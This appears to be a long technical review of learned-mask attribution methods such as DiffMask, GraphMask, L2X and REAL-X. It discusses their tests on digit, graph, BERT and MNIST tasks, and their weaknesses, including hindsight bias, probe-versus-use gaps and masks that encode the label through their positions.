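| Schulz and colleagues | 0.18 |
| Guan and colleagues | 0.24 |
| Exact erasure | 0.27 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.27 |

These figures are for attributions to the feed-forward layer's hidden states. For the input digits, De Cao and colleagues show one example and report that the rest of the test set follows the same pattern. When the probe reads only the embeddings, it keeps every digit, because the embedding of a 3 contains nothing about the query. When it also reads the feed-forward states, it keeps the 8s and 1s and removes everything else.

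DiffMask's perfect score is less impressive than it looks. For a given query, the feed-forward layer produces the same hidden state for every 8, so the probe has to give all the 8s the same score, as the true attribution does. The probe only has to learn to keep both query digits and remove the others. Erasure, by contrast, can choose any of the 1,024 subsets of a ten-digit sequence. In BERT, two occurrences of the same word usually have different hidden states, so the probe can give them different scores.

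### GraphMask and the coloured edges

Schlichtkrull and colleagues ran a similar test with GraphMask, a method for explaining graph neural networks. In these networks, every node has a vector. At each layer, every edge carries a message vector from one node to another, and each node combines its incoming messages into its new vector.

GraphMask trains much like DiffMask, but with a gate for each edge at each layer. A small network computes each gate from the vectors of the edge's two nodes and the message between them. If the gate is closed, a baseline vector learned for that layer replaces the message. In the second run, each layer receives the previous layer's masked output.

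In GraphMask, an edge can be open in one layer and closed in another, unlike a word in DiffMask. GraphMask replaces messages instead of deleting edges because a network trained on nodes with many neighbours may become unstable when nodes have few. With deletion, an edge could seem important only because it adds to the number of neighbours. Training starts with the gates in the top layer and adds those in the lower layers one layer at a time.

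In the test, each graph is a star with 6 to 12 outer nodes, each joined to the centre by a coloured edge. The query names two colours, and the network has to decide whether more edges have the first colour than the second. The network has one layer, sums the messages at the centre and classified every example correctly. Schlichtkrull and colleagues argue that it must use every edge in the two query colours and no others. In the table below, precision is the share of kept edges that the network should need, and recall is the share of needed edges that the method kept. GNNExplainer is an earlier method that fits a soft mask to one graph at a time.

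| Method | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure search | 100.0 | 16.7 | 28.6 |
| GNNExplainer | 100.0 | 16.8 | 28.7 |
| GraphMask, fitted to each graph separately | 96.7 | 26.2 | 41.2 |
| Information bottleneck | 55.3 | 51.5 | 52.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 88.3 | 93.5 | 90.8 |
| GraphMask, amortised | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 |

Erasure kept only edges that the network needed, so its explanations were correct but incomplete. Its recall of 16.7% is what a method would get by keeping one needed edge out of six. When black edges outnumber blue ones, the network can give the right answer with just one black edge left. Otherwise the right answer is no, and the network still gives it with every edge removed.

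Comparing the two versions of GraphMask gives the most direct evidence that amortisation helps. But as in the digit task, the probe had an advantage. All the outer nodes start with the same vector, which depends only on the query, so edges of the same colour carry identical messages. The amortised version has to treat them alike, while the version fitted to each graph can keep one black edge and drop the others. A fairer comparison would give all edges of the same colour one shared gate and fit these gates to each graph separately. With three black edges and two blue ones, this version could still drop the blue edges and keep only the black, for a recall of 60%, so identical messages would explain only part of the gap.

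The information bottleneck method of Schulz and colleagues had an F1 of only 52.6%, even when adapted so that one shared predictor set all the gates without access to later layers. This shows that amortisation is not sufficient. Unlike GraphMask, the adapted method used soft gates, random noise instead of a learned baseline, and a different penalty. The experiment does not separate the effects of these differences.

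Integrated gradients did much better on the coloured-edge task than on the digits, where it was no closer to the truth than erasure, possibly because the two papers scored it differently. Schlichtkrull and colleagues counted an edge as kept if its score was above a threshold, which they chose to maximise F1 on validation data with known answers. A method can do well on this measure just by ranking the needed edges above the rest. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, used for the digits, also penalises unequal scores among the needed inputs.

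### Information that the model may never use

De Cao and colleagues write that DiffMask reveals what a model "knows" at each layer. More precisely, a vote to remove a word shows that a small classifier could predict from the word's hidden state that removing the word would do little harm, but the model may never use this information.

Researchers have raised the same objection to probing classifiers, small networks trained to read a property such as a verb's tense from a model's hidden states. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that the original model's only part in the experiment is to supply the hidden states. High probe accuracy therefore shows that the states correlate with tense, but not that the model uses tense in its predictions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal mechanisms of AI models, similarly notes that later layers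 may never use what a probe can read.

A model can even retain information that is useless for its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help. They then trained a classifier with 200 hidden units, close to DiffMask's 192, to read tense from one network's sentence vectors. On new sentences in both tenses, it was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For a network trained on the same amount of data with mixed tenses, the figure was 82.9%. Much of the information came from the pretrained word embeddings. When they trained the same kind of network on the full dataset, the classifier's accuracy at reading tense fell from 82.5% with pretrained embeddings to 61.4% with random ones.

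This matters for DiffMask because its classifier at every layer receives the word's embedding. A later layer's vote to remove "the" might therefore depend only on which word it is. However, the classifier at the embeddings comes first and can remove such words. If it has learned to do so, most later removals must depend on information added by the hidden states.

A counting experiment with images is closer to the digit task. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black shapes. They tested whether a linear classifier could read the count from individual hidden states, and whether the network's answer depended on those states. For the second test they used activation patching, which copies a hidden state from a run on one image into a run on another. For example, they took one image with two shapes and another with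 only one of them, and copied the shared shape's hidden state from the first run into the second.

In the middle layers, copying this state changed the answer from one to two, although the classifier could not reliably predict the count from such states. In the final layers, the classifier predicted the count from the shapes' states with more than 90% accuracy, but copying them no longer affected the answer. The patching result held across 20 pairs of images, but the images were artificial and all the tests used one small network.

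More recent work has found similar gaps in other models. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), linear classifiers could read many task variables from networks trained on Sudoku, mazes and visual puzzles. Removing the directions the classifiers used had only a weak effect on performance, or about the same effect as removing random ones. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports that a linear probe can read a running count at every tested depth of six open-weight language models, but that the position producing the answer does not use the direction the probe reads.

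The evidence is mixed on whether a model uses the information that a classifier can read from its hidden states. Belinkov describes a 2018 experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues adjusted a language model's hidden states so that a classifier could read grammatical number from them more easily. The model then did better on sentences designed to test subject–verb agreement, which suggests that it used the same information. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as parts of speech from a model's hidden states and found that the properties a classifier could read easily were not always important to the model's performance.

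DiffMask avoids part of the objection because its training intervenes on the model by running it on the masked text. Training penalizes the probe if removing a word changes the model's output too much, whereas an ordinary probing classifier only has to predict a label.

The defence against hindsight bias depends on what the probe cannot read from the hidden states, whether or not the model uses what the probe can read. In the digit task, the probe keeps all the 8s because the feed-forward states don't contain the counts, whatever the GRU does with the other information in them.

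The objection has more force against claims about when a model reaches a decision. De Cao and colleagues say that, on one question, BERT takes 13 to 16 layers to "realise" that a wrong candidate answer is irrelevant. The mask shows that the probe can predict from the hidden states at about that depth that the candidate is removable, but later layers may not use this information. One test would be to erase the information the probe relies on from the hidden states and check whether later layers treat the candidate differently. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), recent work requires such an intervention to remove all of the targeted information and leave unrelated information intact. De Cao and colleagues did not run this test. They also report no control in which the probe reads the states of an untrained network, which would show how much the probe can learn by itself.

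### Hindsight in the upper layers

Withholding later layers protects less against hindsight bias as the probe moves up the model, because the upper layers already contain the answer. In the digit task, the GRU's states contain a running count. A probe that read them could distinguish the first 8 from the others, and one that also read the last state would have access to the answer. It could then keep one 8 and remove the rest, as erasure does. In a transformer, attention can spread the answer to every position. In the vision transformer's final layers, nearly every shape's hidden state contained the total count.

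Multiplying the votes makes this worse. A word removed at the top layer stays removed even if the votes at all lower layers were to keep it, so the mask at full depth includes any hindsight bias from the upper layers.

Neither test could detect this problem. De Cao and colleagues tested the digit network only at its embeddings and feed-forward layer, which both come before the counting. Schlichtkrull and colleagues used a network with a single layer, where the probe reads each message before the centre adds it to the others. The tests show that the method can work where the hidden states do not yet contain the answer.

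Reading the masks layer by layer and relying on the lower ones to judge what the model used introduces the opposite error. At the embeddings, the probe keeps the 3s, which the network ignores, because nothing at that layer shows that they are irrelevant. Masks therefore tend to keep too much near the bottom and may keep too little near the top. In the digit network, we know from the architecture that the feed-forward layer is the right place to look. Nobody knows which layer that would be in a 24-layer BERT, and it may differ from one word to the next. De Cao and colleagues plot the masks at every depth, which at least lets a reader see how much the explanation depends on the layer, whereas a single heatmap averaged over the layers hides this.

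### How certain the known answers are

Both tests compare explanations with an account of how the network must work, but nobody confirmed that account by tracing the computation in either network. The second premise of the digit argument is also slightly too strong. If a ten-digit sequence begins with six 8s, the last four digits can't change the answer. Since no sequence is longer than ten digits, a network could ignore those four and still be right every time. High accuracy shows that a network uses both digits in general, but not that it counts every digit in every sequence.

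The clusters in De Cao and colleagues' plot are also evidence about what one can read from the hidden states, but they do not prove that the GRU treats a 3 and a 5 alike. One could test this by swapping a 3 for a 5 and seeing whether the GRU's last state changes, or by patching individual states as Huang and Chang did. Giving the digits equal credit is a further assumption, because a GRU reads them in order and might give more weight to recent ones.

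There is less room for doubt with the coloured-edge network, because it adds up all the messages at once and so can't stop early or favour recent edges. In both tasks, the doubts concern details, such as a few digits in a lopsided sequence. They cannot justify an explanation of a close contest that leaves out all the 1s.

There is also some evidence from a real network. Schlichtkrull and colleagues removed each layer's edges in turn from a three-layer question-answering network. Accuracy fell by 26 points for the bottom layer and 7 for the top. This fits the amortised masks, which had 52% of their kept edges in the bottom layer and 20% in the top, much better than masks fitted to single examples, which had 0.4% and 91%.

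### When a single 8 is the right answer

Some people want to know which inputs would be enough for a prediction. Suppose an auditor finds that the name of a restaurant chain, by itself, makes a classifier label a review negative. That fault is worth fixing even if the classifier also used the review's complaint about cold soup. For this purpose, the smallest sufficient set is the right explanation, and a mask that kept more words could hide the fault. The single 8 is likewise an accurate answer to the question of what would be enough. Hindsight bias arises only when someone concludes that the model didn't use the other digits.

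DiffMask also relies on sufficiency, since its fidelity constraint tests only whether the kept words are enough to preserve the model's prediction. Because its probe is restricted, it finds a larger sufficient set than exact search would. The idea that this larger set is closer to what the model used is an inference from the probe's design, supported by the two artificial tasks.

Erasure's low recall may be a problem even if the explanations it gives are correct as far as they go. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) makes this argument about methods for studying the internal components of neural networks. In its example, from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so testing one cause at a time would identify neither throw as a cause. Mueller argues that such omissions are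 systematic. If a network tends to store certain kinds of information in several places, a method that overlooks redundant causes will miss those kinds of information more than others.

The same reasoning applies to input words. Reviewers often repeat their main complaint, so a smallest sufficient set of words would tend to keep one mention of it and drop the others. A reader might then underestimate how much of the review supported the verdict.

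Mueller also describes preemption, where one cause takes effect and keeps a backup from acting. If Suzy's rock hits a bottle first and breaks it, Billy's rock does nothing, but it would have broken the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown hers. Language models contain backup components that become active when researchers disable the main ones. Masking a text could likewise activate a computation that had no effect on the model's prediction for the full text. The kept words would then be enough to produce the prediction, but for a different reason than in the full text. Amortisation does not rule this out, since the fidelity constraint compares only the outputs.

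Mueller is cautious about how common these problems are. In neural networks, several causes of the same effect usually add up, so removing any one of them measurably changes it. He adds that nobody had yet found a case like the two simultaneous rocks in a large language model.

He advises testing the effect of adding a cause as well as removing it. In the sequence 8, 3, 8, 1, 8, 1, changing the 3 to a 1 changes the answer from yes to no, which shows that the model's answer depends on the 1s. This test requires one extra run of the model and no probe. With a review, someone would first have to decide which words to add and where, and there are far more possibilities than ten digits.

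## What learned masks show about language models, layer by layer

In the digit and coloured-edge tasks, the design of the network showed roughly what a good explanation should contain, but there is no such reference for language models. De Cao and colleagues used DiffMask to examine two fine-tuned BERT models, one for sentiment and one for question answering, and drew conclusions about what each layer encodes. Some of these conclusions rest on interventions in the model, and others only on what the probe could extract from it.

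### Removing an input and replacing a hidden state

An input mask at layer d marks the tokens that the model can do without, as predicted from the hidden states up to layer d. To test it, the program replaces those tokens' embeddings and runs the whole model again. A state mask at layer d marks the hidden states that the model can do without at that layer. To test this one, the program leaves the input alone, replaces the marked states and recomputes only the layers above. The formula has the same form as before, with hidden states in place of embeddings:

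ĥᵢ⁽ᵈ⁾ = zᵢ⁽ᵈ⁾hᵢ⁽ᵈ⁾ + (1 − zᵢ⁽ᵈ⁾)b⁽ᵈ⁾.

Here b⁽ᵈ⁾ is the learned baseline for layer d, which all positions share.

The two masks can differ for the same token. BERT adds a marker at the start of every text and a separator at the end. Suppose a two-layer model processes "The waiter was charming". Layer 1 copies the sentiment of "charming" to the separator's position, and layer 2 moves it from there to the start marker, where the classifier uses it.

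| Position | Replacing the input | Replacing the state after layer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| "charming" | Output changes, because layer 1 has nothing to copy | No change, because the separator already holds the copy |
| Separator | No change, because layer 1 can still write to that position | Output changes, because the copy is lost |
| "waiter" | No change | No change |

(The second row assumes that layer 1 does not have to recognise a separator before writing there.)

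The layer number d also means something different for each mask. A state mask replaces states at layer d, so it tests that layer directly. An input mask always replaces embeddings, and d determines only what the probe can read. A claim that the model stores information in certain states at layer 10 therefore rests on an experiment at that layer, while a claim that layer 10 represents a word as irrelevant depends on the probe.

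With either mask, the evidence is stronger for removals than for decisions to keep something, because training checks that the output stays about the same after the removals, at least on average. A kept token may be one that the model needs, or one that the probe failed to mark as irrelevant.

### Sentiment: the words and the separator

The sentiment model was a 12-layer BERT-base model fine-tuned on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Its validation F1 score barely changed under either mask.

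| | Share masked | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | none | 37.9% |
| Input mask | 46.3% of tokens | 38.3% |
| State mask | 67.6% of hidden states | 38.9% |

The small gains are probably noise, since the validation set has only 1,101 sentences. But the model evidently performed about as well with a third of the hidden states as with all of them.

The attributions were also stable across five runs with different random seeds, with an average standard deviation of 0.05 for inputs and 0.03 for hidden states on a scale from 0 to 1. An average of 0.05 could still mean that one token in ten flips between 0 and 1 from run to run while the others never change, since a flipping token has a standard deviation of about 0.5. Stability is also no evidence of faithfulness, because all five runs could be wrong in the same way.

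The input masks removed determiners, punctuation and pronouns throughout the validation set, and tended to keep adjectives and nouns. Words that the treebank's annotators marked as strongly positive or negative were kept for more layers than neutral ones. This suggests that the model relied on much the same cues as people do, which also makes the explanations plausible.

De Cao and colleagues add that even the bottom layers "know" that punctuation is removable. At the embeddings, this overstates the evidence, because the probe can simply learn a list of tokens that rarely affect sentiment. The removals show that the model can do without commas in this task, but the information that commas are removable may come entirely from the probe.

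The model could do without the start marker and the separator as inputs, but their hidden states were the most important of all. Near the top of the model, almost every other state was replaceable. De Cao and colleagues suggest that BERT doesn't need the markers as inputs because it can infer them in later layers. Replacing a marker's embedding also leaves its position in place, so later layers can still use that position for storage, as in the two-layer example.

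The classifier uses only the start marker's final state, so a correct state mask at the last layer must rank that marker first. DiffMask ranked it first for 99% of the validation set, compared with 71% for the method of Schulz and colleagues.

The separator has no such check. De Cao and colleagues hypothesise that it collects information from the rest of the sentence through attention. The masks show that the probe did not learn to replace the separator's state, even though the separator is easy to recognise and replacing its state would have lowered the penalty in every sentence. This is fairly good evidence that the model needs the state, but weaker evidence that the state contains a summary of the sentence.

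The separator could instead be an attention sink. Attention weights have to add up to 1, so when no token is useful, transformers often put the weight on one that contributes little. A sink could have the same state in every sentence and still be hard to replace, because all positions share one baseline, and setting it to the sink's state would turn every replaced word into a sink as well. Copying the separator's state from a negative review into a positive one could distinguish the two explanations. If the prediction changes to negative, the separator holds the review's sentiment. If the prediction stays the same, the separator probably does the same job in every sentence.

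### A hotel that disappears after layer 13

For question answering, De Cao and colleagues used the 24-layer BERT-large, fine-tuned on SQuAD. One of their examples is the question about the Broncos that Feng and colleagues had reduced. The passage has one sentence for each team. The Panthers practiced at San Jose State and stayed at the San Jose Marriott, while the Broncos practiced at Stanford University and stayed at the Santa Clara Marriott.

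Exact erasure keeps little more than the answer, "Stanford University", and removes even the question. DiffMask, averaged over the layers, keeps the question, the word for practising in both sentences, and every name that could be an answer. "Santa Clara Marriott" drops out only at layers 13 to 16.

The probe removes the hotel late because it has to apply one rule to every passage, not because the output depended on the hotel until then. Erasure removes the hotel immediately, and the answer stays the same. At the embeddings, "Santa Clara Marriott" looks like any other name, and nouns and proper nouns make up 84% of the answers in SQuAD, so a probe that removed names at that point would often remove the answer. The probe can remove the hotel only once the hidden states distinguish it from the right answer.

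The average for each part of speech fits this account. Conjunctions drop out at the embeddings and prepositions at the first layer, while proper nouns usually last beyond layer 14. So the experiment supports the claim that a small classifier can tell many wrong candidates from right ones from about the middle of the model. Saying that the model "realises" this would imply that later layers use the distinction, which nobody tested. A larger probe might also have found the distinction in earlier layers.

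In the higher layers, the input masks removed more than 95% of the tokens, and the model still gave its original prediction more than 90% of the time. In the remaining cases, the highlighted words do not reproduce the prediction they are supposed to explain, which matters to anyone reading a single heatmap.

When BERT answered wrongly, the masks still kept the words of the true answer about 60% of the time. De Cao and colleagues suggest that the model was still considering the true answer. This may be right, but the fidelity constraint would produce the same result whenever the true answer had a fair share of the probability. Suppose BERT gives a wrong starting position a probability of 0.7 and the correct one 0.3, and that masking the true answer lowers these 0.3 to 0.001 and raises the rest to 0.999. The divergence is

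0.7 ln(0.7/0.999) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.001) ≈ 1.46 nats,

which is above the margin of 1. One can see that the true answer was a serious candidate from the output probabilities, without a mask.

The 60% also has no comparison, because De Cao and colleagues do not report how often the masks kept other names in the same passages. They do not report how many of the wrong answers overlapped with the true one, either. If BERT answers "Stanford" and the annotation is "Stanford University", the mask will keep "Stanford", which is part of the true answer, just because it explains the prediction.

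The state masks give firmer evidence about depth. Above layer 9, more than half of the hidden states could be replaced, and the share rose steeply at layers 13 and 14. Because the states are replaced at the layer being tested, this shows that a minority of positions hold enough information for the answer by then. The masks kept the separators' states at every layer except the last. This exception makes sense because the last layer's states are used only to score where the answer starts and ends, and no later layer can use the separators' states.

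Separators and punctuation also mattered as inputs, unlike in the sentiment model, and punctuation usually lasted beyond layer 17. De Cao and colleagues point out that a separator divides the question from the passage and that full stops mark where sentences end, which matters more for finding an answer than for judging sentiment. The masks fit this explanation but do not test it. One test would be to move the full stops in a passage and see whether the answer changes.

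### Which edges a graph network needs

Schlichtkrull and colleagues used GraphMask on a three-layer network that answers questions by combining information from several documents. Its nodes are mentions of people, places and other entities. An edge connects two mentions if they have the same name, occur in the same document or refer to the same thing (coreference). Pairs with none of these relations get a fourth kind of edge. When GraphMask kept 27% of the edges, the network's accuracy fell only from 59.0% to 58.6%. The last three columns of the table show how the kept edges were distributed.

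| Edge type | Share of all edges | Kept, bottom layer | Kept, middle layer | Kept, top layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same name | 8.1% | 9.4% | 11.1% | 8.9% |
| Same document | 13.2% | 5.9% | 17.7% | 10.7% |
| Coreference | 4.2% | 4.4% | 0% | 0% |
| No other relation | 73.5% | 31.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | 51.6% | 28.8% | 19.6% |

The 51.6% in the bottom row is the bottom layer's share of all the edges kept, not the fraction of its own edges that it kept. If every layer has the same edges and 27% is the rate over all three layers, the layers kept about 42%, 23% and 16% of their edges. These rates are rough, because the same calculation implies that the middle layer kept 11% more same-name edges than it had. The paper must therefore have averaged the two sets of figures differently.

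To check whether the network needed the edges the masks kept, Schlichtkrull and colleagues removed varying fractions of them at random. Accuracy fell to 55.2% with three-quarters of the kept edges left, 47.7% with a quarter left, and 45.2% with none. This supports the masks as a whole but doesn't show that the network needed each kept edge.

The last figure also casts doubt on the layer-removal test, which had seemed to favour amortised masks. Removing only the bottom layer's edges lowered accuracy to 33.1%, which is worse than removing every edge in the network, possibly because only one of the tests filled the gaps with learned baselines. If so, part of the 26-point fall came from giving the network abnormal input, and the bottom layer matters less than the fall suggests.

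An earlier ablation had suggested that coreference edges were of little use, but GraphMask kept some of them in the bottom layer. Only 2.3% of the kept coreference edges duplicated a same-name edge, compared with 32.4% of all coreference edges. Schlichtkrull and colleagues conclude that the network relies on coreference in the harder cases, where the names differ. But the same pattern would appear even if the network used both edges whenever it had both, because the probe is penalized for keeping edges and can learn to drop the redundant one. The experiment can therefore show that coreference edges matter where names differ, but not that the network ignores them where names match.

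The masks also indicate that the network gathers evidence for several candidates. A chain of kept edges connected the query to the predicted answer in 72.1% of cases, and to the average candidate in 69.2%. Across five seeds, the masks had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

The other task was semantic role labelling, finding who did what to whom for a given verb or noun. The edges came from the sentence's grammatical structure. Schlichtkrull and colleagues examined one model that combined a recurrent network with a single graph layer, and another with two graph layers and no recurrent network.

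| Model | Edges kept | F1, all edges | F1, kept edges | F1, half of the kept edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network and one graph layer | 4% | 87.1 | 86.6 | 74.3 |
| Two graph layers only | 16% | 83.8 | 83.1 | 66.1 |

(The 16% covers both layers together, and the paper does not divide it between them.)

These models already had a gate on every message, but the gates evidently rescale messages instead of selecting them, so a low gate value does not mean that a message is unimportant. Dropping the 42% of messages with unusually low gate values lowered F1 by 16.1 points, whereas GraphMask removed far more edges and lowered F1 by less than one point.

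In the model that combines the graph with a recurrent network, the share of grammatical paths with at least one kept edge did not rise with distance from the verb or noun in question, and for nouns it fell. This does not support the suggestion by the model's designers that the graph helps most with distant words, where the recurrent network performs poorly. The share did rise with distance in the model without a recurrent network, which has no other way to carry information over long distances.

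### Five neurons that change a verb

A mask that preserves the output doesn't show whether the model uses the information a probe can read. *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* instead looks for units in a recurrent language model, which has two layers of 650 units, that change the output when overwritten. The model normally prefers a singular verb after a singular subject. The method learns which units to overwrite, and with what values, to make it prefer a plural verb, or to make it prefer a singular verb after a plural subject.

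The same units and values have to work for every sentence. Two further restrictions address problems with other masks. One limits how many mask values may lie between 0 and 1 during training, so that rounding them afterwards does little harm. The other penalises changes in the model's predictions for other words.

| Intervention | Units overwritten | Verb preference flipped |
|---|---|---|
| At the subject only | 5.0 | 88.8% |
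| At every word before the verb | 3.3 | 99.3% |

Intervening on an average of 5.7 units at the subject also flipped the model's choice between "he" and "she" for a person identified only by profession in 95.8% of cases. On five retrained copies of the language model, the method flipped the verb 88.7% of the time with 4.7 units. It also identified the two grammatical-number units that Lakretz and colleagues found in 2019 by switching off one unit at a time, although one appeared in only 44% of runs. REINFORCE took at least seven times as long and gave worse solutions.

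These results are stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy that the model uses these units, because overwriting them changes the verb. They show that the units can control the verb, but not that the model normally chooses the verb through them. For two units, the learned value was −1.00, the lower limit of an LSTM unit's range, and ordinary sentences may never push them that far. Copying the values from a sentence with a plural subject would be a fairer test. The paper suggests that the model stores the subject's number elsewhere and that these units only trigger that storage.

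The claim that the units have no other discernible role also needs qualification. When the intervention applied at every word, dropping the penalty for changing other predictions led the method to choose interventions that changed them more, raising their average divergence from 0.075 to 0.208 nats.

### From BERT to generative models

The models discussed so far date from 2017 to 2020, and current language models differ from them in size, training and which parts of the text each position can use. Every position in BERT can use the whole text, while a position in a generative model can use only what comes before it, so a full stop in the middle of a prompt cannot use information from a question at the end.

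Newer work on which tokens mattered to a prediction often leaves out learned masks. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on question answering and sentiment, the same two kinds of task as DiffMask. It compares its method with gradients, attention and ways of decomposing the hidden states, but not with a learned mask. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) looks for the layer at which a prediction forms by passing each layer's hidden states through the model's own output layer and recording the probability of the true next token. This needs no trained probe but, like a probe, only reads the states.

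Learned masks have lasted better for locating components. Arora and colleagues found that two attention heads, in layers 15 and 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, ranked high for subtraction, addition and a task about months. Their masks intervene on the heads themselves, so the layer numbers give the actual locations of the components being tested.

Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) tested the finding about separators more directly, without learned masks, in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model to answer logic puzzles such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" At each layer, they set to zero either the hidden states of the full stops and question mark or all the others. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of the DeepSeek model's 24, and none of Gemma's. The importance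 of punctuation in BERT therefore does not predict its importance in other models.

Even the GPT-2 result needs care, because the question mark comes last in the prompt and generative models normally produce the answer from the last position. Its importance in the top layers may therefore reflect where the output is read, as with BERT's start marker. The full stops are more informative. Chauhan and colleagues copied the state of the first full stop from one prompt into another and asked about the sentence it came from, a test that could distinguish a summary from an attention sink. In the DeepSeek model, the share of answers that fitted the copied sentence jumped from about 20% to about 60% at layer 4 and then fell back. The share also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2 but hardly changed in Gemma. So the full stop does seem to carry some information about its sentence at that layer in DeepSeek and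 GPT-2.

An odd result from GPT-2 shows a weakness of all sufficiency tests. At layer 4, accuracy was high when only the question mark's state remained. Restoring more of the other states gradually lowered accuracy while the full stops' states stayed at zero. A state mask that kept only the question mark would pass the usual test, which would not detect that restoring some of the removed states breaks the prediction.

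*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), a method for decomposing a model's weights, has a stricter requirement. It counts a piece of a weight matrix as unimportant for an input only if removing any amount of it, along with any amount of the other unimportant pieces, leaves the output unchanged. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of this idea to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. As in DiffMask, a trained function predicts which pieces matter for each input. But training also searches for the most damaging combinations of removals and penalises the decomposition if any of them changes the output. To check their understanding, Bushnaq and colleagues edited the weights by hand and changed the model's predictions about emotions as intended.

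Applied to words, the stricter rule would reject some explanations that erasure accepts. In the sequence 8, 3, 8, 1, 8, 1, a single 8 is enough for the answer yes, but restoring both 1s changes the answer to no. To pass, a mask has to keep all three 8s, so that the answer stays yes whichever other digits are restored, but it could still drop both 1s. The rule would therefore correct half of the hindsight bias in this example, and the other half would still depend on what the probe can read.

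## Masks that carry the answer instead of the evidence

Rationale models, which predict from a selection of the input's words, can be less faithful than claimed because the unselected words can still influence the prediction by influencing the selection. In the worst case, the model encodes the whole answer in which words it selects, even though the words themselves contain no information about it.

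Suppose an input has ten positions and belongs to one of ten classes. A selector network receives the whole input, identifies its class, k, and keeps only the value at position k. A predictor network then receives this one value and must predict the class. If the two networks train together, the predictor can learn to ignore the value and use only its position. It will be right every time, even if the value has no connection with the class. Someone who sees one highlighted position and perfect accuracy will probably conclude that the value there determined the class.

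This is encoding: the mask conveys the prediction through which inputs it keeps, rather than through their content.

### Classifying digits from one pixel

L2X, the method that always keeps k inputs, has this two-network design. Chen and colleagues introduced it in *Learning to Explain* (2018). The selector makes k soft draws from a distribution over the positions, and each input's mask value is the largest value it got in any draw. Multiplying the inputs by their mask values sets the removed ones to roughly zero. When the aim is to explain a fixed classifier, training maximises

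E[Σ_y p_m(y | x) log p_θ(y | x ⊙ z)],

in the notation of *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022). Here p_m is the classifier, p_θ is the new predictor and x ⊙ z is the masked input. The classifier only supplies the target. The masked input goes to the new predictor, which can learn a code.

INVASE, which Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar published in 2019, gives each input feature its own yes-or-no gate and penalises the number of features kept. It also trains a third network on all the features, but only to make the gradient less noisy.

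Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, tested both methods on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. L2X classified 96.0% of the test images correctly from a single pixel, compared with 97.8% for a network that used all 784. One pixel cannot distinguish ten digits that well, so the selector must have recognised the digit and passed on the answer through the pixel's position. (A kept black pixel can carry such a code only if black is not stored as zero, since it would otherwise look the same as a removed pixel.)

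Jethani and colleagues prove by counting that keeping one input can be enough to convey the class. There are D ways to keep exactly one of D inputs. If the inputs together determine the class and there are at most D classes, the selector can keep a different position for each class, and the predictor can look up the class from that position. No other solution is more accurate, so if the objective penalizes every kept input, any solution that keeps more than one scores worse.

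If the class is uncertain, the mask has to encode a probability, which takes more masks but few extra inputs. A text of 25 words has 326 masks that keep at most two words, which is enough to encode the probability of "positive" in steps of about 0.3 percentage points.

The original justification for L2X was that it finds the inputs with the most information about the output. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that this holds only if the predictor gives the true probability of each label given the kept values. But a predictor trained with the selector also uses the selector's choice of which values to keep.

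### Leaving out the input that decides

Joint training has a second flaw, which Jethani and colleagues illustrate with patients who have chest pain. If troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, a heart scan is the best guide to whether the patient will survive, but if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can use the troponin value to choose between the scan and the X-ray, then keep only the chosen image. The predictor can infer from that choice whether troponin was abnormal, so keeping the value would increase the training penalty without improving accuracy. A doctor looking at the mask would not learn why the scan mattered for this patient.

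Jethani and colleagues prove that the best solution leaves out such inputs whenever the label comes from a decision tree whose branches end in different sets of inputs. They tested this on three artificial datasets with eleven inputs, where the sign of the eleventh determines which group of the others produces the label. L2X kept the eleventh input in 24% to 62% of cases and INVASE in 38% to 47%, compared with a theoretical rate of zero. Jethani and colleagues attribute the difference to imperfect training in INVASE and to L2X's fixed k, which can leave room for an extra input.

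Chen and colleagues had tested L2X on a similar dataset, in which one input determines which others matter, and it outperformed every method they compared it with. The two findings are compatible because, in the tests by Jethani and colleagues, L2X found about 80% of the relevant inputs overall, even though it often missed the deciding one.

### An evaluator trained on random masks

To detect encoding, Jethani and colleagues train a separate network, EVAL-X, to predict the label from a random subset of the inputs. In each training example, a coin flip decides whether to keep each input. The masks are therefore independent of the label, and EVAL-X can't learn to infer the label from them. At best, EVAL-X gives the true probability of each label given the kept values.

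REAL-X uses the same idea to train a better selector. It trains its predictor on random masks and trains the selector against that predictor. BASE-X, built for comparison, uses the same optimisation method but trains the selector and predictor together. These are the results on MNIST.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
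| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

When EVAL-X made predictions from only the pixels that L2X kept, it did hardly better than guessing. The fairest comparison is between BASE-X and REAL-X, where separate training raised the score by 30 points. BASE-X had encoded some 1s and 7s by keeping a few pixels or none.

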